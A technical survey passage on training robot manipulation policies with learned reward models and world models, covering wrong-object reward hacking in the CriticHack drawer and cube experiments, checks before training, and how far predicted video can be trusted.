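$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at any other step} \end{cases}$$

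$C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. In a successful attempt, the rewards from any step onward add up to minus the number of steps remaining, so faster successes have a higher total reward.

A single label doesn't show which movements in an attempt were useful. A second network, the value function *V*, therefore learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards from the camera images and the instruction. The advantage of a movement compares the predictions before and after the next *N* steps:

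$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that 200 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The advantage is 200 − 50 − 120 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the original prediction. During training, the policy's prompt contains the words "Advantage: positive" if this number is above a threshold for the task and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. At run time, developers prompt the policy with "Advantage: positive", much as they prompt π0.7 with a quality of 5. The full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on varied laundry and espresso making, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

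Human labels reduce the risk of rewarding a policy for pursuing the wrong object, but they don't eliminate it. If a robot is asked for butter and delivers soup, a person who knows the request will label the delivery a failure. But the policy learns from a value function's estimates for short stretches of movement. If the estimate rises as the gripper approaches the soup, that stretch can still receive a positive label.

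### Asking a general-purpose model

The easiest learned reward to build uses a VLM without adapting it to robots. One common method converts the instruction and the camera image into embeddings (lists of numbers) and uses their similarity as the reward. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this method with CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model. The embeddings of their robot images grouped by camera angle instead of by task. During a successful button press, the reward fluctuated when it should have risen. A policy can exploit such a reward by changing the camera image without getting closer to the goal.

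Another method is to show a VLM a video and ask whether the robot has succeeded. Gumbsch and colleagues tried this on a simulated task in which an arm picks up a nut and fits it onto a peg. The VLM often reported success as soon as the arm picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose, but the policies never completed the task. This is a clear case of reward hacking, and a developer who measured the true success rate would notice it.

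To reduce false reports of success, Demo2Reward uses a second VLM to rewrite the instruction. It tests each version on clips from a few demonstrations and keeps a new version only if it scores better, counting a false report of success 100 times as heavily as a missed success. On a can-moving task, the best rewrite reduced false reports from 26.1% of unfinished clips to none, but it also reduced correct reports from 100% of finished clips to 68.8%. Both results come from the clips that guided the rewriting, so they may be optimistic. Still, on a real robot, a policy trained with a rewritten instruction did about as well at putting a lid on a pot as one trained with a hand-written success check.

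Demo2Reward's clips all come from demonstrations of the correct task, cut off at different points. They can teach the VLM not to report success too early, but none of them show the robot finishing the same action on the wrong object.

### Models trained to score robots

A model trained on robot videos can give more reliable scores, but most robot datasets contain few failures to learn from. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures from recordings of successes. It keeps a video but changes the instruction, so a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. It also cuts videos short to represent unfinished attempts. Its models learn to score a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (task fully completed).

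In a comparison of 22 VLMs, the 8-billion-parameter model, RoboReward-8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 averaged 0.91. Lee and colleagues then used each model to train a policy on a real arm, with a person's scores for comparison. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull out a drawer |
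|---|---|---|
| None (policy before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, they also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of policies trained with it. They conclude that accuracy on recordings is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness in training.

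A reward model, like a policy, can learn the wrong goal from its recordings. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a robot that watches someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. The learned reward may favour packing paintbrushes when the person wanted art supplies in general. What a reward model learns about the instruction depends on which attempts it is trained to tell apart.

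Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters, learns from both single videos and pairs of videos. It has three outputs (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *ROBOMETER*, 2026). The progress output estimates, for every frame, how much of the task the robot has done, from 0 to 1. In an expert demonstration, the training target is the fraction of the video that has passed. The success output gives the probability that the task is complete at each frame. The preference output predicts which of two videos shows the robot following the instruction better. This output mainly helps train the model, since scoring an attempt requires only one video.

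The pairs come from a collection of more than a million recordings of robots and people. There are three kinds:

| Kind of comparison | Preferred video | Other video |
|---|---|---|
| Different expertise | A better attempt at the task | A worse or failed attempt at the same task |
| Different tasks | A video of the instructed task | A video of another task, with a progress target of 0 |
| Video rewind | Part of an expert demonstration | The same part with some or all of it played backwards |

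These comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts without anyone estimating how far each one got. Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in new recordings. On a scale from −1 to 1, the ranking measure was 0.31 for a version trained only on progress, 0.54 after adding comparisons that excluded failed attempts, and 0.64 when failed attempts were included.

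The comparison between different tasks is meant to make the score depend on the instruction. But two recordings from such a large collection will often show different rooms and objects, so the reward model can usually take the scene shortcut too, matching the instruction to the scene without identifying which object the robot moved. Few of the training pairs may require a finer distinction, such as telling the middle drawer of a cabinet from the upper one.

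Robometer nevertheless worked well as a reward for a VLA policy. In 45 minutes of practice on a real arm, π0's success rate on a one-step task rose from 20% to 85%. The practice left π0's own weights unchanged and trained a separate network to choose the policy's starting noise. With the smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached only 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error. (Developers also use reward models to score imagined video and to detect failures while a robot is running.)

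### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* tests whether Robometer avoids this problem. In its main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't open the middle drawer far enough.

The policy is a diffusion policy, which generates action chunks from random noise much as π0 does, but it has no VLM and learns only one task. It learned first from demonstrations, then from 5,040 practice attempts in each training run. Its reward was Robometer's success probability at the last of eight video frames. As a control, the researchers trained the same starting policy in the same way but took the reward from the simulator, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested each policy on the same 512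 simulated starting conditions.

Before practice, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The changes after practice, in percentage points, were:

| Reward used in practice | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
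| The simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training with Robometer's success probability as the reward, the policy opened the wrong drawer about 25% of the time and succeeded about 27% of the time. In the control, the policy learned the task without this side effect, so the reward was responsible. Across five training runs per reward, the wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's measurement (95% interval about 5 to 13 points). Three more runs of each gave a similar result. This is reward hacking, because opening the wrong drawer earns a high score, but unlike in the nut example, the policy also gets better at the real task.

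The researchers repeated the experiment with a second starting policy and compared each attempt before and after practice to see where the new failures came from. Of the attempts that had failed in some other way, such as by not opening either drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 attempts changed from successes to wrong-object failures, and 50 changed from wrong-object failures to successes. Practice had mostly taught the arm to open drawers, and the reward did little to favour the correct drawer.

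Rescoring the same videos with different instructions confirmed this. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so they depend on the type of task. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than those that opened the upper one (0.60).

Robometer's published recipe treats an attempt as finished once the success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

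The policies also ran on a physical arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row below combines 120 trials. For the trained policies, these are 40 from each of three training runs.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 13 (10.8%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| Practised with Robometer | 21 (17.5%) | 29 (24.2%) |
| Practised with the simulator's measurement | 24 (20.0%) | 12 (10.0%) |

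The policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than they succeeded. Their wrong-object failure rate was 14.2 points higher than the control policies' rate (95% interval about 4 to 25). The increases in success over the starting policy are less certain because their intervals include zero.

### How a good accuracy figure hides the problem

A developer would normally test a reward model on recorded attempts before using it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer looks good on this measure, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

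However, this figure averages over two kinds of failure. If *S* stands for successes, *W* for wrong-object failures, *N* for other failures and *F* for all failures, then

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda)A_{S,N}$$

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so λ is 0.17. The other failures were easy to recognize, with an AUROC of 0.914. Between successes and wrong-object failures, the AUROC was only 0.539. The combined figure is

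$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had ranked successes and wrong-object failures randomly relative to each other, its overall AUROC would have fallen only to about 0.844. In the study with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures usually scored higher than successes (the AUROC between the two was 0.372), yet the overall AUROC was still 0.813.

The correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found does not rule out this problem, because their measure of accuracy is also an average over all attempts. They judged the resulting policies by success rate, which rose in *CriticHack* too. A reward model can therefore be accurate on average and improve a policy's success rate while teaching the policy to act on the wrong object.

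### Why successes and wrong-object failures both increase

The scores of the starting policy's attempts are enough to explain most of this. Reinforcement learning methods often reward a policy for scoring well but penalize it for moving too far from where it started. If π₀ is the starting policy (not the VLA policy π0), π is the new one, and τ is a complete rollout with reward *r*(τ), the quantity to maximize is

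$$\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\, r(\tau) \;-\; \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau) \log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a multiplier μ enforces. At the maximum, a small change in the probability of any one rollout makes no difference, so

$$r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} - \beta - \mu = 0$$

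The terms β and μ are the same for every rollout. Solving for π(τ) gives

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A large β leaves the policy almost unchanged, and a small one concentrates it on the highest-reward rollouts. Amin and colleagues quote the same formula with the advantage in place of the reward.

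For the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. With 1/β = 2, the formula gives:

| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23% |
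| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47% |

Training increases both kinds of completed drawer-opening, successes and wrong-object failures, and reduces the low-scoring failures. Successes score slightly higher than wrong-object failures, but this raises the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures only from 1.22 before training to about 1.30 afterwards.

Using the average score for each outcome is a simplification. The exact multiplier is the average of exp(reward/β) over rollouts with that outcome, which gives extra weight to the highest scores. With individual scores and β matched to the measured rise in reward, the formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. Some difference is expected because the formula accounts only for changes in how often existing behaviours occur, while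 practice can also create new ones.

For small changes to the policy, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all rollouts. A wrong-object failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success, because most of the starting policy's attempts are clumsy failures that score lower still.

With stronger optimization, the highest individual scores matter more than the averages. A test of this used a frozen policy that could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A developer would probably notice that drop, but moderate optimization is harder to judge from the success rate because the policy does get better at the task.

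### Checking a reward before training

Since the formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, a developer can use it before training:

1. Run the starting policy, for example a few hundred times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

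If wrong-object failures score higher than successes, training will probably make them more common. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in one training run. A simulator can label the attempts, or a person can label them by watching the videos. On the starting policy's videos from the physical robot, Robometer gave average scores of 0.59 to wrong-object failures, 0.34 to successes and 0.10 to all attempts. The check would therefore have been a reason not to use Robometer on the physical robot too.

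The last step requires some knowledge of how the policy fails. In the second task, an arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. In half of the policy's demonstrations the arm stacked the decoy, and the policy mostly chose a cube by its position. A wrong-object stack therefore tends to take the place of a correct one, so wrong-object stacks should be compared with successes rather than with all attempts.

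Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube that was. The researchers predicted that training would favour this position, and so would increase wrong-object stacks when the decoy stood there. They made the following predictions before training:

| Position of the target | Colour of the decoy | Will wrong-object stacks increase? | Result |
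|---|---|---|---|
| First | Almost the same red | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Almost the same red | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Almost the same red or blue | No | 18% → 0% |

The third case differs from the first because Robometer can distinguish a blue cube from a red one. The policy chose the same position for both decoy colours, and on average the scores favoured the target's position.

In the second case, wrong-object stacks scored 0.52 on average, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts, but training eliminated them because correct stacks scored 0.73. Comparing wrong-object stacks with all attempts would have led to the wrong prediction that training would favor them. The 88% success rate in that case is also weak evidence that the policy learned to recognize the target, because a preference for the second position would produce the same result.

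The check's prediction was correct in all nine main training studies, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions in advance. Several studies used the same drawer task and starting policy, so the evidence is less varied than it would be from nine separate tasks.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, stopping training early reduces it but does not prevent it. The second drawer policy's wrong-object failures had already risen slightly a quarter of the way through training, and they kept rising at every later test. The researchers also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction. This made the ranking worse because it lowered the scores of successes more than those of wrong-object failures.

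One remedy was to train a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. With this classifier as the reward, the second policy's success rate rose by 15.8 points and its wrong-object failures did not increase. But such a classifier needs new labels for each task, which a general reward model is meant to avoid.

The other remedy changes the video frames that the reward model receives. After each simulated attempt, the researchers restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and re-render the frames for Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, that drawer appears in its original position, so opening it earns no credit.

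This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training policies with these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the large increase, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29.

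Re-rendering the frames without resetting the objects did not help, so the gain came from the reset. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved by more than a millimetre also failed on the drawer task. Nearly every successful attempt had nudged another drawer, and under this rule success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

Resetting the other objects is a problem when the robot should leave them alone. If the robot knocks over a glass while fetching the butter, the glass will be upright again in the images that the reward model scores. The method removes the credit for moving the wrong object but doesn't penalize disturbing it, so discouraging that would require a separate penalty. Resetting could also hide necessary work if the robot had to move an unnamed object out of the way.

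### How far the results apply to VLA policies

The policies in *CriticHack* learn a single task and receive no instruction, so we can't tell from them how training would affect a VLA policy's ability to follow one. A VLA policy can distinguish the requests for the two drawers, but if the reward model scores both drawers similarly whichever one the instruction names, training will do little to reinforce using that ability.

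The π0 experiment with Robometer had a better outcome. Liang and colleagues report that π0 learned to avoid moving the wrong object, and its final success rate was 85% over 20 trials, with only three failures of any kind. Robometer may have distinguished the objects in that scene better than it distinguishes drawers. Running the check on π0's original attempts would show whether wrong-object failures scored below average.

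Whether wrong-object failures become more common also depends on the starting success rate. With the drawer scores above, a policy that succeeded in 90% of attempts and split its failures equally between the two kinds would have an average score of about 0.616. Wrong-object failures score 0.61, just below that average, so the formula predicts that they would slowly become less common. The risk is therefore greatest early in practice, when most attempts are clumsy failures. Many VLA policies would start at this stage if asked for an unfamiliar object.

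Resetting the objects requires a simulator, so it can help a policy that practises in simulation and then moves to a physical robot, as the drawer policies did, but not one that learns directly in a real kitchen. For robots that learn in a real kitchen, the reward model has to improve. *CriticHack* recommends training reward models on failures in which a robot performs the requested action on a different object in the same scene.

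Relabelling existing videos could supply such failures with little effort, since a video of the middle drawer opening can be labelled as a failed attempt to open the upper one. RoboReward is already trained on relabelled videos, but when the instruction named the upper drawer, RoboReward-8B gave an average score of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the upper one. The new instructions would probably have to target this distinction by naming a different object and keeping the action the same.

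## Training and testing inside learned world models

Practice on a physical robot is slow even when a reward model scores the attempts, because someone has to put the objects back after each one. Developers can avoid much of this work by letting the policy practise in video generated by a world model. This kind of world model predicts what the cameras will show after a particular movement, whereas π0.7's world model generates an image of the goal from a subtask sentence. If the predicted video is wrong, the policy can learn movements that succeed only in the video.

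### How practice in predicted video works

Each rollout begins with a real camera image. The policy proposes an action chunk, the world model generates the frames that should follow, and the policy uses those frames to choose its next chunk. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, write the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s_t, I), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid \hat s_t, a_t)$$

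where *I* is the instruction, π the policy, *M* the world model and *ŝ* the predicted scene. The world model receives the actions but not the instruction.

When the rollout ends, a reward model judges whether the robot did the task. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, generate rollouts in groups of eight and compare the rewards *R* within each group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

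A positive advantage *Â* for a rollout makes the actions in it more likely. If two of the eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success that a real robot could not reproduce gets the same advantage as one that it could.

### Successes that exist only in the video

A learned world model may show a failed grasp as a success. Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so its training data rarely includes a closed gripper rising without the object. If the gripper closes on the edge of a pack of butter, for example, a real pack would slip, but the model may show it rising with the gripper. Liu and colleagues found that existing world models often showed a success when a small error in the actions should have caused a miss.

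Guo and colleagues tested Ctrl-World, a world model trained on a large collection of robot recordings. They gave it recorded actions from 50 clips in which the robot touched an object, then compared its predicted outcomes with the real ones.

| Extra training for Ctrl-World | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
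| Expert demonstrations and the policy's own rollouts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

When the world model was trained on demonstrations alone, 11 of the 39 successes in its predicted video were false. If practice rollouts resembled these clips, more than a quarter of the rewarded rollouts would fail on a real robot.

A policy can also learn actions that trigger such errors. In one physical task in *World-VLA-Loop*, the robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of practice, the policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube, and the world model predicted the result of this movement badly. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. A better reward model would not necessarily help, because even one that scored the predicted video perfectly could not detect that the prediction was wrong. As in *CriticHack*, the problem was not apparent from the success rate, which rose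 from 8 to 12 of 30 trials on the physical robot.

### Which policies look better than they are

World models tend to overestimate the success of weak policies most, since weak policies make more of the mistakes missing from the world model's training data. *GroundedDream* (2026) tested several versions of a policy in Ctrl-World and in a conventional simulator. It reports that Ctrl-World overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made the differences between versions look smaller.

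*DreamTrue* (2026) gives figures for a similar comparison, using 240 recorded action sequences from four VLA policies. For its baseline world model, the fitted line between the real success rate *x* and the predicted rate *y* was

$$y = 0.919x + 0.087$$

A policy with a real success rate of 10% would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one with a real rate of 90% would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The paper's own world model, which was trained further on the effects of different actions, reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The "real" outcomes also came from a simulator.

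Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, used a physical robot instead. They ran π0 and π0.5 on five tasks, with ten episodes per task in the real world and in each world model. Ctrl-World often predicted success where the policy failed on the real robot from the same starting image. Their own world model overestimated success less. They trained it partly on altered demonstrations, shifting the movements in time by up to 0.6 seconds, changing their size by up to 15% and adding a gradual drift. No real video shows the results of these altered movements, so a second network predicted the future scene in compressed form and scored the generated frames against that prediction. The two world models also use different video generators, so the altered movements may not explain the whole difference.

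### Better predictions and larger gains

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained policies inside three versions of one world model. The first version was trained on no recordings from the relevant LIBERO suite, the second on 10 demonstrations and the third on 500 rollouts. Each cell below gives the Fréchet video distance (a measure of video error, where lower is better), followed by the policy's gain in success rate in percentage points.

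| Suite | No recordings | 10 demonstrations | 500 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 92 / +11.2 | 61 / +18.6 | 24 / +27.4 |
| LIBERO-Object | 233 / +0.8 | 114 / +13.8 | 27 / +33.4 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 90 / +8.0 | 50 / +6.2 | 22 / +11.2 |
| LIBERO-Long | 56 / +15.6 | 44 / +16.4 | 39 / +18.4 |

On three suites, the policy improved more when the predicted video was more accurate. On LIBERO-Goal, the second version predicted video more accurately than the first but improved the policy less. The reward came from a general-purpose VLM that recognized only 24.5% of successful LIBERO-Goal rollouts, so better video could not help much.

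In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared training environments while keeping the starting policy, reward model and training settings the same. On two tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, practice in the world model Ctrl-World raised the policy's success rate from 70.7% to 76.6% on one and from 72.7% to 78.5% on the other. Practice in their own world model raised it to 91.8% and 93.8%, close to the 94.5% and 98.8% it reached after extensive practice in the simulator itself.

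The most careful physical test, in *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), compared policies trained in a world model before and after the model was repaired using simulated examples of different actions from the same starting state. Each policy had 50 trials in each of four scenes, with identical object placements and an operator who did not know which policy was running. The success rate rose from 46.0% to 76.5%.

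### Adding failures and near misses

The most direct remedy is to train the world model on more failures. Liu and colleagues collected rollouts that almost succeeded, such as a gripper closing just beside a cup, because these look like successes until the last moment. They used about 50 successes and 50 near misses for each LIBERO or physical task. On two LIBERO tasks and one physical task, the predicted outcome matched the actual outcome in 90% to 92% of clips. Without the near misses, the match rate fell to between 54% and 66%.

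They also trained the world model to predict the reward together with the video, by adding a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} + \lambda \sum_t \lVert \hat r_t - r_t \rVert^2$$

Here *r* is the recorded reward, *r̂* is the predicted reward, and λ sets the weight of the second term. To predict the reward, the network has to distinguish a grasp from a near miss, even when the two differ by only a few pixels. Removing the second term lowered the match to between 68% and 80%. Even the full model showed the wrong outcome in about one of every nine clips across all tasks.

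### Being stricter about success

A stricter threshold for counting a rollout as successful can remove doubtful successes from the training data. The reward model in *VLAW* is a VLM that judges whether the robot completed the task. In a check on 40 labelled rollouts, its yes-or-no answers misclassified 8 of 18 failures as successes. Guo and colleagues therefore count a rollout as a success only if the VLM gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced these errors, but it also removes some genuine successes from the training data.

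A threshold works only if the video looks doubtful. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* adds a check on the world model's prediction. Whenever the VLM classifies a rollout as a success, the world model generates it again from the same actions but with new random noise. If the second video shows a failure, the rollout is excluded from training. The check raised average success across the LIBERO suites from 49.4% to 52.3% with the first version of the world model. It would miss an error that the world model makes every time, such as attaching the butter to a closed gripper, because both videos would show a success.

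### Keeping predictions short

Errors also build up because the world model predicts each set of frames from frames it has already generated. Liu and colleagues found severe degradation after about 300 frames, so they left LIBERO-Long out of their training experiments.

*WoVR+* shows how this affects a long task, packing a phone in a box in four stages over about 70 seconds. When the world model predicted the whole task from the start, objects drifted or disappeared, and it increasingly overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. Zhou and colleagues therefore started practice rollouts from recorded images at the beginning of each stage, with a separate reward for each stage. Measured over 20 trials, success on the physical robot rose from 30% to 75%, compared with 55% when practice used the same rewards but always began at the start of the task.

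The 75% success rate depended on giving all four stages equal practice as well as on shorter predictions. When the researchers trained the policy on each stage only as often as full rollouts reached it, success fell to 20%, mainly because the policy failed at closing the lid.

Exploration can also take a policy into situations that the world model predicts poorly. Adding separate random noise to each action in a chunk makes the arm jitter. Zhou and colleagues instead apply the same noise to the whole chunk, which makes the movements smoother. On the two RoboTwin tasks, shared noise led to final success rates of 91.8% and 93.8%, compared with 74.2% and 86.3% for separate noise.

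### Refreshing the world model

As the policy improves, it makes movements and mistakes that are not in the world model's training data. *VLAW* therefore alternates between updating the world model and updating the policy. In each round, the researchers run the current policy on a physical robot 50 times per type of task, update the world model with the results, and use it to generate 500 predicted rollouts. They then train the policy to imitate the successful rollouts, both real and predicted.

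Over two rounds, π0.5's average success rate on five types of task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. With imitation of only the real successes, it reached 75.2%, so most of the gain came from the real rollouts, and the predicted ones added 11.6 points. In *World-VLA-Loop*, a refresh corrected the policy's tendency to move in front of the cube, and successes on that task rose from 12 to 16 out of 30 trials.

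The original WoVR method includes a similar refresh, but Zhou and colleagues also improved the policy without one. They collected 120 physical rollouts for each of six tasks, trained the world model once and then trained the policy inside it. Average success rose from 39.2% to 55.8%. How soon a world model needs refreshing probably depends on how much the policy's behaviour changes.

### Comparing predicted and physical results

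Developers also use predicted video to choose between policies without testing them all on a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures how good an evaluator is by the correlation between predicted and real success rates across policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877, with 20 physical and 50 predicted rollouts per policy.

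Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be inaccurate. If three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, predictions of 60%, 70% and 80% have a correlation of 1 with the real rates. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this kind of upward bias in both world models it tested. Both models made the tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality.

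The choice of comparison also matters. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* fed the world model each policy's complete action sequence, so the policies never had to react to predicted images. *WoVR+* let its policies react and reports a correlation of 0.97, but over only six combinations of task and policy. Some of that correlation may arise because some tasks are harder than others. *Physical Canvas* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating the correlation within each task. The correlation averaged 0.885 for one world model and 0.602 for another.

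In the largest of these studies, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the results of robot movements. They compared its predictions for eight versions of a VLA policy with physical trials, running more than 1,600 trials in the whole study. People scored the eight-second videos. The world model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, so overestimation, though common, is not universal.

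### Can predicted video test instruction following?

Choromanski and colleagues also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects to the starting images. When they asked one policy to put a pink brush in a bowl, the predicted video showed the arm going to a banana instead. In many of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy went to a more familiar one. Target replacement tests are used to detect this pattern, and the researchers found it without building a simulated brush or setting up a real one.

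When the edited scenes were recreated with real objects, a new target object reduced success more than a new background or added distractors, as the world model had predicted. This supports the predicted success rates, but it does not confirm how often the physical arm went to the wrong object. The policies were also hard to rank because all of them did badly with new objects.

Predicted video is probably most reliable before the gripper touches anything. To show that the arm is heading for the banana, the world model only has to draw the arm's movement correctly and keep the objects recognizable. *PlayWorld* also describes instruction following as easier to assess than precise contact. A test that records which object the arm approaches therefore requires less accuracy from the world model than one that records whether the brush ends up in the bowl.

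The second kind of test requires the world model to show an unusual outcome, but the world model may have been trained on the same recordings as the policy. If those recordings always show the banana going into the bowl, the world model may predict a grasp of the brush badly, and a policy that follows the instruction would then appear to fail. The world model may also give the policy inaccurate images. Wang and colleagues observed objects reappearing at their original positions after the robot had moved them, because the world model relied too heavily on the first frame.

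World models that receive text can make wrong-object errors of their own. In tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the text-guided model ABot-PhysWorld often showed the robot grasping an object that the instruction did not name. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a video generator that was given an instruction in which the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but showed the robot lifting it. A world model that receives only actions cannot misinterpret an instruction, but it can still favour outcomes that were common in its training data.

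Developers can check for this before testing a policy. They could record a person steering the arm to each object in turn, give the world model those actions, and see whether the correct object moves in the video. For the butter and soup, the video would have to show the soup moving when the recorded arm grasped the soup, even in a scene where the training data always showed the butter moving. If the world model passes, a wrong-object failure in its video is more likely to come from the policy, though confirming this still requires a physical trial. Choromanski and colleagues ran such a trial for safety problems. Their predicted video showed a policy closing a laptop with scissors still on it, and a physical robot then did the same with props.

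## Tests of instruction following on physical robots

Jiang and colleagues ran the same target replacement test in the LIBERO simulation and on a physical robot. In simulation, π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of trials and for the scene's original target in 86.5%. On the physical robot, the figures were 10.8% and 80.8%, so the failures in LIBERO are not just a product of simulated images or physics. But these policies were fine-tuned on a few scenes, and Physical Intelligence reports much better results for π0.7, whose training was far broader.

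### Target replacement on a real arm

The physical test used six scenes with the same six objects in different layouts. The instruction was always to pick up an object and place it in the basket, and only the object's name changed. Jiang and colleagues counted the robot as going for an object if the arm made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it. They recorded this for both the requested object and the original one, separately from whether the robot finished the task.

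| Setting and policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation, GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation, FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation, LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot, π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
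| Physical robot, GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, policies that also learn to predict video. Both did worse than π0.5, although learning to predict video might be expected to help a policy identify which object a request refers to. This result makes sense if the recordings of a scene always show the same object moving, because a policy can then predict both the video and the actions from the scene alone. FastWAM seems to depend on the scene most. When Jiang and colleagues replaced its instruction with a random sentence, it still completed 87.0% of the original LIBERO-Object tasks, compared with 64.9% for π0.5.

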